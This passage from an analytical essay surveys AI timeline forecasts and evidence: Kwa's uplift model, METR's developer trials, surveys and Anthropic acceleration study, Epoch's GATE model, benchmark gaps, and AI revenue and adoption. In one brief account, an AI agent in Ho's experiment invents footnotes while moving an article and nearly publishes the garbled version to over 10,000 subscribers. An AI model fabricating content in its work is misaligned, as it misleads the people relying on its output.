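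Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or someone deliberately slowed it. A member of the AI Futures Project thought Kwa's model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa replied that his own views were more uncertain than its output. Another reader removed all software progress from the model and found that growth in computing power alone still led to 99% automation by 2045. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed link between effective compute and automation. Kwa agreed that the shape of this curve was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

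### 1.6 or 1.8, and how to convert it

In the discussion of his model, Kwa argued that existing guesses about uplift were already evidence against very late dates. He took an uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026 from the AI Futures Project's website, which corresponds to 37.5% automation. He assumed that automation a year earlier was at most 20%, which corresponds to an uplift of at most 1.25. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 would then have risen from at most 0.25 to 0.6 in one year.

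If that growth continued, uplift would reach 20, or 95% automation, around the end of 2029. Kwa concluded, more cautiously, that dates after about 2045 were unlikely. By this reasoning, METR's slowdown result is evidence for shorter timelines, because the less AI helped in early 2025, the faster its contribution must have grown since.

But the argument depends on the value for 2026, which nobody had measured. A member of the project replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend. The member also corrected the figure to 1.8, because the project had changed the parameter at the last minute without updating its website. With 1.8, the same extrapolation reaches 95% automation in autumn 2028, more than a year earlier.

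Both figures are for parallel uplift, which compares AI's help to having more engineers, whereas METR's trials measured serial uplift, which compares it to having faster engineers. The AI Futures Project converts parallel to serial uplift by taking the square root, so 1.6 becomes 1.26 and 1.8 becomes 1.34. Kwa raised parallel uplift to a power between roughly 0.1 and 0.3, which turns 1.8 into a figure between 1.06 and 1.19. The choice of conversion method affects the result more than the choice between 1.6 and 1.8. The methods differ partly because Kwa's exponent also reflects how far extra labour can speed up research when computing power is fixed, which the project handles in a separate step.

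Squaring the serial uplifts from METR's late-2025 trial, 1.22 and 1.04, gives parallel uplifts of 1.49 and 1.08, which can be used in Kwa's model. The table shows when 99% automation would arrive if effective compute kept growing at Kwa's January 2026 rates. The dates are earlier than his own median because he expected growth in computing power to slow.

| Parallel uplift in January 2026 | Origin of the value | Share of tasks automated | Date of 99% automation |
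|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | Top of Kwa's range | 50% | Early 2031 |
| 1.80 | AI Futures Project, corrected | 44% | Spring 2031 |
| 1.60 | AI Futures Project's website | 38% | Autumn 2031 |
| 1.49 | METR, developers returning from the first trial | 33% | Late 2031 |
| 1.33 | Bottom of Kwa's range | 25% | Spring 2032 |
| 1.08 | METR, newly recruited developers | 8% | Late 2033 |

The trials covered only coding, while Kwa's uplift covers all AI research, so the two METR rows probably overstate the share automated. Even so, the whole range of starting values moves the date by less than three years. With a starting uplift of 1.6, Kwa's range for v moves it by more than five years, from the end of 2028 to spring 2034. The date was also most sensitive to v and β in Kwa's own tests, and a single trial cannot measure v.

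### Asking people and reading transcripts

METR's later work supports the claim that AI helps programmers more than it did in early 2025, but gives only a rough idea of how much more. Showing directly that the slowdown result was out of date would require repeating the trial with newer tools. The second trial came close to doing this, but its data were unreliable, so METR planned to use questionnaires and records of AI use as well.

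One METR researcher analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff generated in January (METR, 2026). An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people had actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher treated these figures as a soft upper bound and believed true productivity gains were substantially lower. The method covers only tasks that people chose to do with Claude Code, which may be the ones where it helps most.

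METR's survey, published in May, covered 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, founders and managers. Participants came mainly from GitHub, university and conference directories, X, METR's staff and their professional contacts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of the value of their work. It could examine public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have corrected for the self-deception that the first trial found, overcorrected for it, or done different work.

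Survey respondents recalled a 1.3x gain for March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way. Developers in that trial believed they had a similar gain, 1.25x, while they were being slowed down, so the survey does not show that the slowdown finding was wrong.

The increase to 2 by March 2026 is more informative. If respondents overstated by the same proportion in both years, and if value and speed moved together, multiplying the trial's 0.84 by 2 ÷ 1.3 gives about 1.29 for 2026, close to the 1.22 that METR measured for returning developers in late 2025. But the constant overstatement is an assumption, because METR knew of no study besides its first trial that compared beliefs with measurements for the same people.

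### Inferring uplift from merged code

In July, Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. His square-root rule converts that rise into an uplift of 2.83 for researchers' work as a whole. One objection is that the extra code may be useless unless researchers also do more of their other work, such as planning experiments.

Kwa tested this by varying how easily code can replace other work. If the two complement each other, researchers shift time away from coding, so coding must have become much faster for output to rise eightfold. In one such case, coding is 23 times faster, takes 17% of their time and gives an uplift of 2.75. If code can replace much of the other work, researchers spend more time coding. In one case, coding is 4.8 times faster, takes 83% of their time and gives an uplift of 2.91. The estimate barely changes because the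 eightfold increase limits the possible combinations of coding speed and time spent coding. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, he got between 2.33 and 2.66.

All of these results assume that a line of code is worth as much as before. Kwa used METR's 2025 trial to estimate how much wordier AI makes code. Developers in the trial wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). Applying the central figure to Anthropic lowers the uplift to roughly 2. Kwa doubted that wordiness explained most of the recent increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and code per person then rose from 2.5 times its former level to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. He settled on an uplift of about 2.5 for AI coding agents alone.

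Nate Rush, a co-author of the developer trial, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had put too much weight on a single measure. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times and Kwa's argument fails. Under Kwa's square-root rule, that would mean an uplift of about 1.6 times.

The 2025 trial gives Rush's caution some support. Developers there wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task and took 1.19 times as long, so they wrote about 1.5 times as many lines per hour. The square root of that suggests an uplift of about 1.24, but the measured uplift was 0.84. Even the bottom of the range for wordiness gives slightly more than 1. The trial involved different tools and people, and a change from 1.5 to 8 is much harder to attribute to wordiness, but the one available check shows that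 merged code can rise while programmers slow down.

### Feedback loops

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), METR researcher Cunningham and eight colleagues instead asked whether AI's help with research is strong enough to keep accelerating progress by itself. They multiply the elasticities around each feedback loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If better AI raises research output, and more research output improves AI, the product shows how much of an initial improvement comes back after one trip around the loop. When the product is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

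From a rough calculation with existing data, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be strengthening. Kwa's February model agrees. There, a 1% gain in software efficiency raises uplift by v × f per cent, research output by α times that amount, and software efficiency by 1/β times the result. The strength of the loop is therefore

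α × v × f ÷ β

With middle values and 37.5% of tasks automated, this is about 0.04. Even with every parameter at its most favourable and nearly all tasks automated, it is only about 0.8. The model reaches 99% automation because companies keep adding computing power and staff.

A forecaster can therefore expect rapid automation without expecting runaway growth. The strength of the loop also depends on f, so the loop should have been weaker in early 2025, when AI could do fewer tasks. METR's slowdown result is consistent with a weaker loop, but it doesn't fit this formula because f would have to be negative.

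### Measuring acceleration inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines.

Their main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 allows for more than statistical error.

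The result depends on which models and methods the researchers use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that estimates from different analyses of the benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argued that those models ruled out interpreting the public data as a single jump from Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying pace.

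METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, although it thought that causes other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

The benchmark figures imply a much smaller gain. The AI Futures Project derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from them, which by Greenblatt's rule of thumb means that researchers produce about 2.6 times as much as they would without AI. That is close to the 2.5 that Kwa inferred from merged code for a period a few months earlier. Applying the same rule to both ends of METR's range gives an uplift between 1.5 and 5.7. The figure of about 1.6 implied by Rush's doubts also falls within that range.

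The November study also relies on the kind of automatic scoring that METR had questioned in August 2025. If benchmarks overstate usable ability by a constant amount, the comparison of growth rates still holds. If the gap between benchmark scores and usable ability has widened since October 2025, some of the apparent acceleration is not real. METR acknowledged that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. It also noted that the estimate might prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

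Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from resolving these doubts. The company said it withheld confidential information that could help competitors move faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but defends the decision, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

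On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The result seems to have surprised METR's team. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

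The study is good evidence that AI now contributes substantially to research at one leading company. It is indirect evidence about the maintainers in the 2025 trial, because they work on different software, with publicly available models, under different standards.

### Comparing one model with another

At the end of November, METR researchers Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published a pilot experiment that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), they randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

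The design gives up some realism. Making a script run faster is a well-defined goal with a number to optimise, so the task is closer to a benchmark than to the maintenance work in METR's first trial. Participants also couldn't choose tasks that suited them or withhold any, practices that had spoiled the second trial.

The experiment also measures only Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.6, so a forecaster has to assume an uplift for Opus 4.6 to estimate Fable 5's uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 gave the uplift of 1.22 that METR measured for returning developers in late 2025, Fable 5 would give about 2.2. If it gave the newly recruited developers' 1.04, Fable 5 would give about 1.9. Even if Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast as they are without AI. These estimates assume that the 1.8-fold gain on this one task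 would hold for the rest of their work.

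## Epoch AI: the GATE model and the gap between benchmarks and work

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it affects other people's timelines even when it makes no forecast itself. METR measured Anthropic's progress with a version of the index, and Lifland used the index to estimate the pace of software progress for the AI Futures Model. In 2025 Epoch also released GATE, an economic model of AI automation, and its staff have written essays on why AI that does so well on benchmarks has changed so little at work.

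Neither the GATE model nor the essays are official Epoch AI forecasts. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI says that the predictions are conditional on the model's assumptions and do not represent its own forecasts. The essays appear in a newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, which Epoch AI (2026) described in its review of 2025 as commentary by individual authors, speculative where appropriate. In *Economic impact of AI*, on its website, Epoch AI says there are strong arguments that automation will be transformative, but that its effects and their timing are still uncertain.

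### How GATE turns compute into output

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research into better chips and software to maximize long-run consumption. Spending on AI raises effective compute, the same combination of computing power and software efficiency that the AI Futures Model uses. The planner then splits effective compute between training better AI and running existing AI.

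Training determines which tasks AI can do. Once effective compute passes a starting threshold, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do, f, is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

Here C is the effective compute behind the best AI system, with an allowance for letting the system think for longer. C₀ is the threshold below which the share of tasks AI can do stays at 10%, and T is the amount at which AI can do every task. Epoch's central settings put C₀ at about 10^30.5 operations and T at 10^36.5, a value it took from Cotra's 2020 report. Six tenfold increases in compute therefore take AI from 10% of tasks to all of them, and each adds 15 percentage points.

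The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. In GATE, letting an AI think longer can have the same effect as increasing its training compute by a factor of up to about 300, so the training run would have to grow roughly 200-fold before the share of tasks automated began to rise above 10%.

The rest of the compute runs "digital workers", who join people on the tasks that AI can do. Only people can do the other tasks, and this holds growth back because tasks in GATE are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If AI could supply unlimited labour for 30% of tasks, and everyone who had done those tasks moved to the remaining 70%, the economy would have about 2.5 times the effective labour of one without AI, using the model's central value for how strongly tasks complement each other. With the same capital, output would be about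 80% higher, or only 43% higher if nobody could change tasks.

### Why slow adoption has no place in the model

GATE has about 40 parameters, and none sets a delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms letting it do that task. As soon as AI can do a task, the model's planner uses it wherever the benefit exceeds the cost of the compute. The planner doesn't have to persuade managers or rewrite contracts, and it knows in advance how automation will unfold.

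A few of GATE's settings have nearly the same effect as an adoption delay. Running AI takes compute, so an ability can exist before there are enough chips to use it widely. If AI could have done the hardest tasks at the start of 2025, the compute that the paper counts as available for running AI would have supported only about 10,000 digital workers on them. Building more chips is slow, and it gets disproportionately expensive when the model's planner speeds it up. Epoch set the timescale at two years because a survey of 635 chip factories found that construction took between 1.6 and 2.2 years.

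Users can also switch on three settings that slow growth or investment. One stops workers from moving out of automated tasks, another makes investors unsure how much of the economy AI will ever be able to automate, and the third reduces research spending because AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. Even with all three on, firms in the model still use AI for whatever it can do.

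The "FLOP gap" (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the unit of compute) sets C₀. It is the proportion of the distance from the 2025 training run to full automation, measured in tenfold increases in compute, over which the share of automated tasks rises. The central value is 55%, though the evidence for it is weak by the paper's own account. A larger gap means that automation starts earlier and proceeds more gradually. The gap represents a limit on what AI can do at each level of compute, not customers' reluctance to use it, although it is the setting most likely to be mistaken for an adoption delay.

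Field evidence would also most naturally enter the model through the gap, but it would have little effect on when AI reaches full automation. A forecaster might take the best agent's 2.5% automation rate on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 as a sign that AI had barely begun to automate work, and lower the gap from 55% to 40%, the bottom of Epoch's range. Automation would then start at about 10^32 operations instead of 10^30.5, but each later tenfold increase would add 21 percentage points instead of 15, and AI would still reach every task at 10^36.5. To delay full automation substantially, the forecaster would have to raise T, which Epoch thinks could lie anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41, and a score on freelance projects doesn't show how much to raise it.

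### What the median settings predict

With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who worked on the model, called this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, who were not involved in the model, said the figure had them practically falling out of their chairs.

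Growth comes early in the model because partial automation already has large effects. Annual growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", when AI can do between 50% and 70%. The 80% gain in output calculated above would be about 22% a year over three years.

The early date also depends on the planner investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's output. The paper's estimate of actual initial spending on AI computing is $200 billion a year, less than a hundredth as much. The 2027 figure therefore assumes conditions that already did not hold when Epoch released the model, regardless of later findings about programmers or freelancers.

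In the post that launched the model, *GATE* (2025), Epoch had called the immediate jump in investment unrealistic and advised readers to treat the results as a qualitative description of how automation might unfold. It expressed more confidence in the finding that, even on conservative assumptions about research, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. That finding also depends on GATE's assumption that every task becomes automatable once there is enough compute.

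Potlogea and Ho then applied all three brakes at once. The model's economy still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peaks, and growth became explosive around full automation. The brakes on research spending and investor confidence lowered the model's AI investment in 2025 only from 24% of world output to about 15%.

Epoch's researchers couldn't identify the main cause of the mismatch with real investment, and they accepted that GATE might be wrong in ways that investors could see. But they also thought the result was at least some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI. That was an unusual conclusion, since the more obvious explanation for a hundredfold miss is that the model leaves something out.

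Potlogea and Ho had already reported critics' complaint that GATE ignores the time a technology takes to spread through the economy and the robots that physical work would need. They also reported the opposite complaint, that the model is too cautious because it rules out AI improving its own software very rapidly and leaves out productivity growth beyond the automation of tasks. They worried that if they kept adding bottlenecks, they would at some point be forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. That worry is fair if a modeller picks a delay to make growth look normal, but it applies much less if the delay is estimated separately, for instance from surveys of how firms use AI.

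Epoch appears not to have published any revision of GATE that responds to the field evidence. Potlogea and Ho wrote in June 2025, a month before METR's first trial. In the launch post, Epoch had promised a further paper examining the predictions in more detail. In January 2026, after the trial and the Remote Labor Index were both public, Epoch still listed calibrating GATE with real-world data as further work. The main default settings in the model's documentation match those in the March 2025 paper.

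### A long timeline that came before the evidence

Epoch staff who helped build GATE didn't necessarily believe its default timeline. Ege Erdil, whom Epoch AI credits with starting the project and building its early prototype, argued in spring 2025 that AI able to do all remote work was probably decades away. A week after the launch, he discussed the model in the Future of Life Institute interview *How Close Are We to AGI?* (2025), which also covered how AI might affect wages and what could change his timelines.

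Erdil held this view before METR published its slowdown result and before the Remote Labor Index existed, so neither can have caused it. Because both results fit the slow progress he already expected, it is hard to learn anything from his having no need to change his dates. The rise in freelance scores during 2026 is a better test of a long timeline, because someone expecting decades of gradual progress should find it surprising.

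Potlogea and Ho thought it was a mistake to be nearly certain that explosive growth was impossible or that it was coming. They favored moderate confidence in either direction.

### Explaining why benchmarks ran ahead of work

The essays address a narrower question than GATE does: why AI does so little professional work when it now scores as well as professionals on several tests of that work.

One early explanation in Epoch's newsletter was that researchers had never meant benchmarks to measure economic value. In 2016, people working on language models didn't think of them as candidates for paid work, so they may have settled for simple, cheap proxies for real tasks. AI then improved faster than they had expected and outgrew the tests. This is plausible for the older benchmarks, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's GDPval, which was probably expensive to make. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, estimated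 that the experts' time alone would have cost about $700,000 (1,320 tasks of seven hours each, at $75 an hour), and he thought the total probably ran into millions.

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Ho argued that even expensive benchmarks have to be quick and easy to run repeatedly, which limits them to clean, self-contained tasks, so researchers have been "searching under the streetlight", measuring what is easy to measure. GPT-5.2 matched the human experts on GDPval shortly after the benchmark's release, but AI's economic effects remained muted, and Ho concluded that GDPval was falling short as a leading indicator of automation.

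Ho may have given up on GDPval as a leading indicator too soon. A leading indicator should move before the thing it predicts, and GPT-5.2 came out only about two months before his essay. Firms could hardly have reorganised their work in that time, even if GDPval were a perfect guide. Ho needed evidence that AI still couldn't do the messier work, and his own experiment provided some.

In a discussion with him on Epoch AI's podcast, two of his colleagues disagreed about how surprising the gap was. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, thought people had expected too much from benchmarks. He agreed with a comparison between GDPval's self-contained tasks and bug fixing, which AI can now do without having replaced programmers. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch, thought the error was more systematic. If he had known in 2020 that AI would correctly answer half of a set of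 hard graduate-level science questions, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than followed. He suspected that long, complicated real work is inherently hard to capture in a test.

Results on Adamczewski's benchmark, MirrorCode, show that a task's length alone does not stop AI from completing it. The AI gets an existing program's documentation and a working copy to experiment with, but not the source code, and must replicate the program exactly. The best systems reliably rebuilt a program with about 16,000 lines of code, which Adamczewski guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. The task is long, but the AI can always check whether its version behaves like the original.

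This complicates Lifland's method, which allows for the gap between benchmarks and real engineering by requiring a longer time horizon. If AI can already do weeks of precisely specified work but fails at vaguer work that takes an afternoon, horizons measured on well-specified tasks might grow very long without AI gaining the missing ability. The ability might equally improve as horizons grow, and the length of the tasks is not enough to tell which will happen.

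Burnham added that useful technology takes time to spread. He believed that if AI had stopped improving at the level of GPT-4, people would still have spent years finding uses for it.

### Ho's attempt to automate his own job

Instead of benchmarks, Ho suggested that people try AI on tasks they do regularly, judge the results themselves and repeat the exercise as AI improves. He chose three tasks from his work at Epoch that he expected to be fairly hard for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. He counted a task as done only if he would have used the result. For the article task, he gave the AI two rounds of comments, as his colleagues would.

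| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild GATE's interactive website from the paper and the original site | Working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, but with so many faults that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website | Main text moved to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

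Claude Code quickly produced a website that looked right, but its simulated economy grew far more slowly than GATE's. Because rebuilding GATE was a coding task with a fairly clear goal, Ho used METR's trend to forecast it. The 50% time horizon was about six hours and doubling twice a year, which he took to mean tasks of about a day by the end of 2026. He thought the rebuild would take a person several days. But six hours doubled twice is 24 hours, and METR counts working time, so the trend implies tasks of about three working days and is more favourable than he allowed. His 10% forecast rests mostly on his suspicion that GATE's unstable calculations would need a lot of patient checking.

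The article went worse than Ho had expected from a task he finds easier himself. Claude Opus 4.5 left out graphs, sources and some of the survey questions it was meant to discuss, and explained results with unsupported claims. About 40 comments from Ho fixed some of the problems and introduced others. He had no trend to extend here and admitted to forecasting on "vibes". One reason for his later date was that AI companies have more commercial incentive to improve at coding than at writing. By his figures, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 people in writing jobs with median pay of about $70,000, which makes the total wage bill roughly nine times as large for software. Good writing is also harder to score automatically, which makes it harder to train for.

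Publishing the article, the dullest of the three jobs, takes Ho about two hours. One agent could not copy the whole text out of Google Docs at once and began reading it from screenshots. Another moved the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point hovered its cursor over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than 10,000 subscribers. Ho cited a finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI has to operate a computer by sight, though they grow about as fast. That would cut a five-hour horizon to between three and seven and a half minutes. At two doublings a year, the horizon would reach two hours between early 2028 and the autumn of that year. Ho's estimate of an even chance by mid-2028 falls within that range.

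The experiment was small, and its only judge was evaluating whether AI could do his own job. He spent less than an hour on each task and acknowledged that heavier users of AI might get more out of it. But his colleagues' later tests of AI on Epoch's regular work suggest the same conclusion.

Ho expected the last of the three tasks to be automated in early 2029, but he did not conclude that AI would take his job then. The three tasks were only part of his job, and he hadn't looked for the ones that would be hardest to automate. When AI takes over one part of the work, people move to whatever it still does badly. For example, he and his colleagues prepare for podcasts by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, they would contribute by understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups during the recording.

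Nobody knows how far this can go, because the remaining obstacles often become visible only once earlier ones are gone. Ho therefore thought that people who reduce a job to a single activity and forecast when AI will be able to do it will usually forecast too early. He expected AI to do large parts of his current work between 2027 and 2029 and to take over the whole job a handful of years after that. He accepts that the last bottleneck will eventually fall. His argument implies a longer gap between automating familiar tasks and automating a job, but it gives no way to estimate that gap.

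The same reasoning adds to the uncertainty about how long the last few per cent of a programmer's work will take to automate, because people may not have thought to list some of it.

### Measuring use and revenue

During 2026 Epoch paid more attention to how people use AI. Its January plans included a larger polling programme, indicators of business adoption and, if it could find a funder, a detailed study of how AI spreads across countries and uses.

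Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) began with whether AI can go from narrow tasks to messier, open-ended jobs. By August, Epoch's polling showed that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task. The essay treated any change in this pattern as a sign that more serious labour market disruption was coming and that AI companies' revenue would keep growing fast. The tests it listed that go beyond narrow tasks included the Remote Labor Index and Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates.

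The polling result is hard to interpret. People might hand over only part of a task because AI fails at the rest, or because they have never thought to try the whole task. Asking those who had tried the whole task why they stopped would help distinguish these explanations.

Revenue is easier to track, and Epoch's newsletter has called it AI's most important number. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compiles the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The last column of the table converts the companies' revenue growth rates into doubling times.

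| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Annual growth rate since the previous date | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 7 months |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold | 5 months |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold | 4 months |

Companies of this size almost never grow so fast, and growth normally slows as a company gets larger. The totals are approximate. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud providers, whereas OpenAI counts only its share, so Anthropic's figures look larger by comparison. Growth may have slowed during 2026. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again, though You and Bye advised against relying on such small differences.

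They thought coding agents might have caused the acceleration. On this account, agents became good enough to be widely useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and customers rushed to buy them. OpenAI's revenue rose in a similar way after ChatGPT, from about $28 million in 2022 to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If coding agents follow the same pattern, revenue growth will soon slow unless AI reaches another threshold, such as completing large projects unaided or doing office work outside programming.

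Like the AI Futures Project, You and Bye extrapolated revenue to the size of the world economy, which it would reach in roughly six years if it kept tripling annually. They used this extrapolation, which they did not consider a reasonable forecast, to argue that within six years either growth will have slowed or AI will have reshaped the economy, and that each further year of tripling makes the second outcome more likely.

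This is evidence about adoption as well as capability, and You and Bye could not fully separate the two. They thought that if AI stopped improving, revenue would keep rising for a while as more people adopted existing systems. How long it rose would depend on whether each improvement in AI attracts its own wave of new customers or the whole market is approaching saturation.

### Is adoption the bottleneck?

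According to the adoption-lag argument, AI can already do much more than firms use it for, and firms will take years to reorganize their work around it, so flat employment figures are weak evidence about what AI can do. The argument has some initial plausibility because earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly.

The argument can also be tested. If slow adoption is holding AI back, AI should do well when someone removes the obstacles to adoption and gives it the work.

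On the Remote Labor Index, no manager has to approve a purchase or retrain a team, so slow adoption cannot have caused the 2.5% score of October 2025. Ho's test removed the same obstacles. He believes he uses AI more than 99% of people do, and he wanted it to succeed. In both cases the AI was given the work and did it badly, so its limited capability was enough to explain why it was not replacing freelancers or newsletter writers at the time.

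METR's first trial is less clear-cut. Fewer than half of its developers had used the AI editor before, and learning to use a tool well is part of adoption, so some of the slowdown could be an adoption lag. METR's later measurements can't isolate this lag, because the tools improved while people were learning to use them.

The rise in freelance-work scores fits a capability limit much better than slow adoption. The automation rate does not depend on the habits of clients and employers, so its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% came from changes in the models and the equipment that testers gave them. Better equipment might count as adoption, because firms also have to learn how to set AI up, but GPT-5.5 scored low even with the improved equipment, which suggests that better models mattered more.

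Revenue growth is also evidence against a strong version of the argument. When coding agents became more useful, spending on AI more than tripled in about eight months, so some customers evidently adopt useful new abilities very quickly. But software companies are probably the fastest adopters, and paying for a tool is much easier than reorganising a company around it. Hospitals, law firms and government offices could take far longer.

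Slow adoption was a better explanation for AI's limited impact at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, because more of AI's ability was going unused. If AI can acceptably complete two-fifths of a set of freelance projects, clients who still pay people for similar work either do not know this, do not trust it or would not save much by switching. Small savings may be a good reason for some clients not to switch, since the testers' spending cap for Fable 5 was not far below the price the median client had paid.

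Researchers could help decide between these explanations by comparing demand on freelance marketplaces for each type of project with AI's pass rate on that type. If commissions fell within months for work that AI had just learned to do, and held steady elsewhere, adoption would be fast and ability would be the constraint. If commissions stayed the same for work that AI had done reliably and cheaply for two or three years, that would be strong evidence of a lag. A long pause in the release of better models would provide another test. If adoption lags, AI revenue should keep growing for years as customers catch up, so revenue that levelled off within a few months would count heavily against that explanation.

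Forecasters who took the 2.5% score as a limit on AI's ability had a reason to lengthen their timelines in October 2025 and a reason to shorten them when the score reached 41.3%. Those who dismissed the first score as a symptom of slow adoption cannot consistently treat the second as new evidence about AI.

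## Independent forecasters: what would change their minds

When a forecaster publishes dates without a large forecasting model, there are no parameters for a trial to change. Readers learn how a study changed the forecast only if the forecaster reports it, and it helps if the forecaster said beforehand what would move the date. In October 2025, FutureSearch and the programmer Andrej Karpathy each explained why they expected slow progress. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research shortened his timelines in early 2026 and named the measurement that would shorten them much further. Later in 2026, Ramez Naam argued that AI's help with AI research was too weak to keep accelerating progress by itself.

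### FutureSearch and the companies' priorities

FutureSearch's median date for the Superhuman Coder, 2033, was the latest in the AI 2027 timelines forecast. Dan Schwarz, who produced FutureSearch's forecast with four colleagues, praised the other forecasts but expected practical obstacles to take longer to overcome. FutureSearch thought that AI 2027 might underestimate how much programmers need to know about their organisation and colleagues. It also noted that the scenario requires at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own use. It doubted that many would, since OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI.

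FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) checked that second doubt company by company. Only Anthropic seemed to be concentrating on coding agents to speed up its own research. OpenAI had built Codex but had moved towards consumer products such as its Sora app. Google DeepMind hadn't changed course, and xAI and Meta were focused on AI companions. FutureSearch added that Anthropic, as the most safety-conscious of the companies, was also the most likely to slow down when its models became risky. It called this "light" evidence for its longer timelines and announced no new median.

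Schwarz wrote that his own view was closer to the short timelines popular in San Francisco than to his company's median. He named no result that would change the forecast, but proposed to revisit it in six months.

The review also counted the other forecasters' later dates in FutureSearch's favour. One of these, from Nikola Jurkovic, is the most specific record of METR's first trial moving a forecast. In July 2025, he wrote of "one of the most important results for my personal timelines to date". He said it was a big part of why his median for AI that could do more than 95% of the remote jobs of 2022 had moved from about three years away to about four. The quotation doesn't name the result, but he almost certainly meant the slowdown METR published that month. Lifland had cited the trial alongside corrections to his model, without saying how much each contributed.

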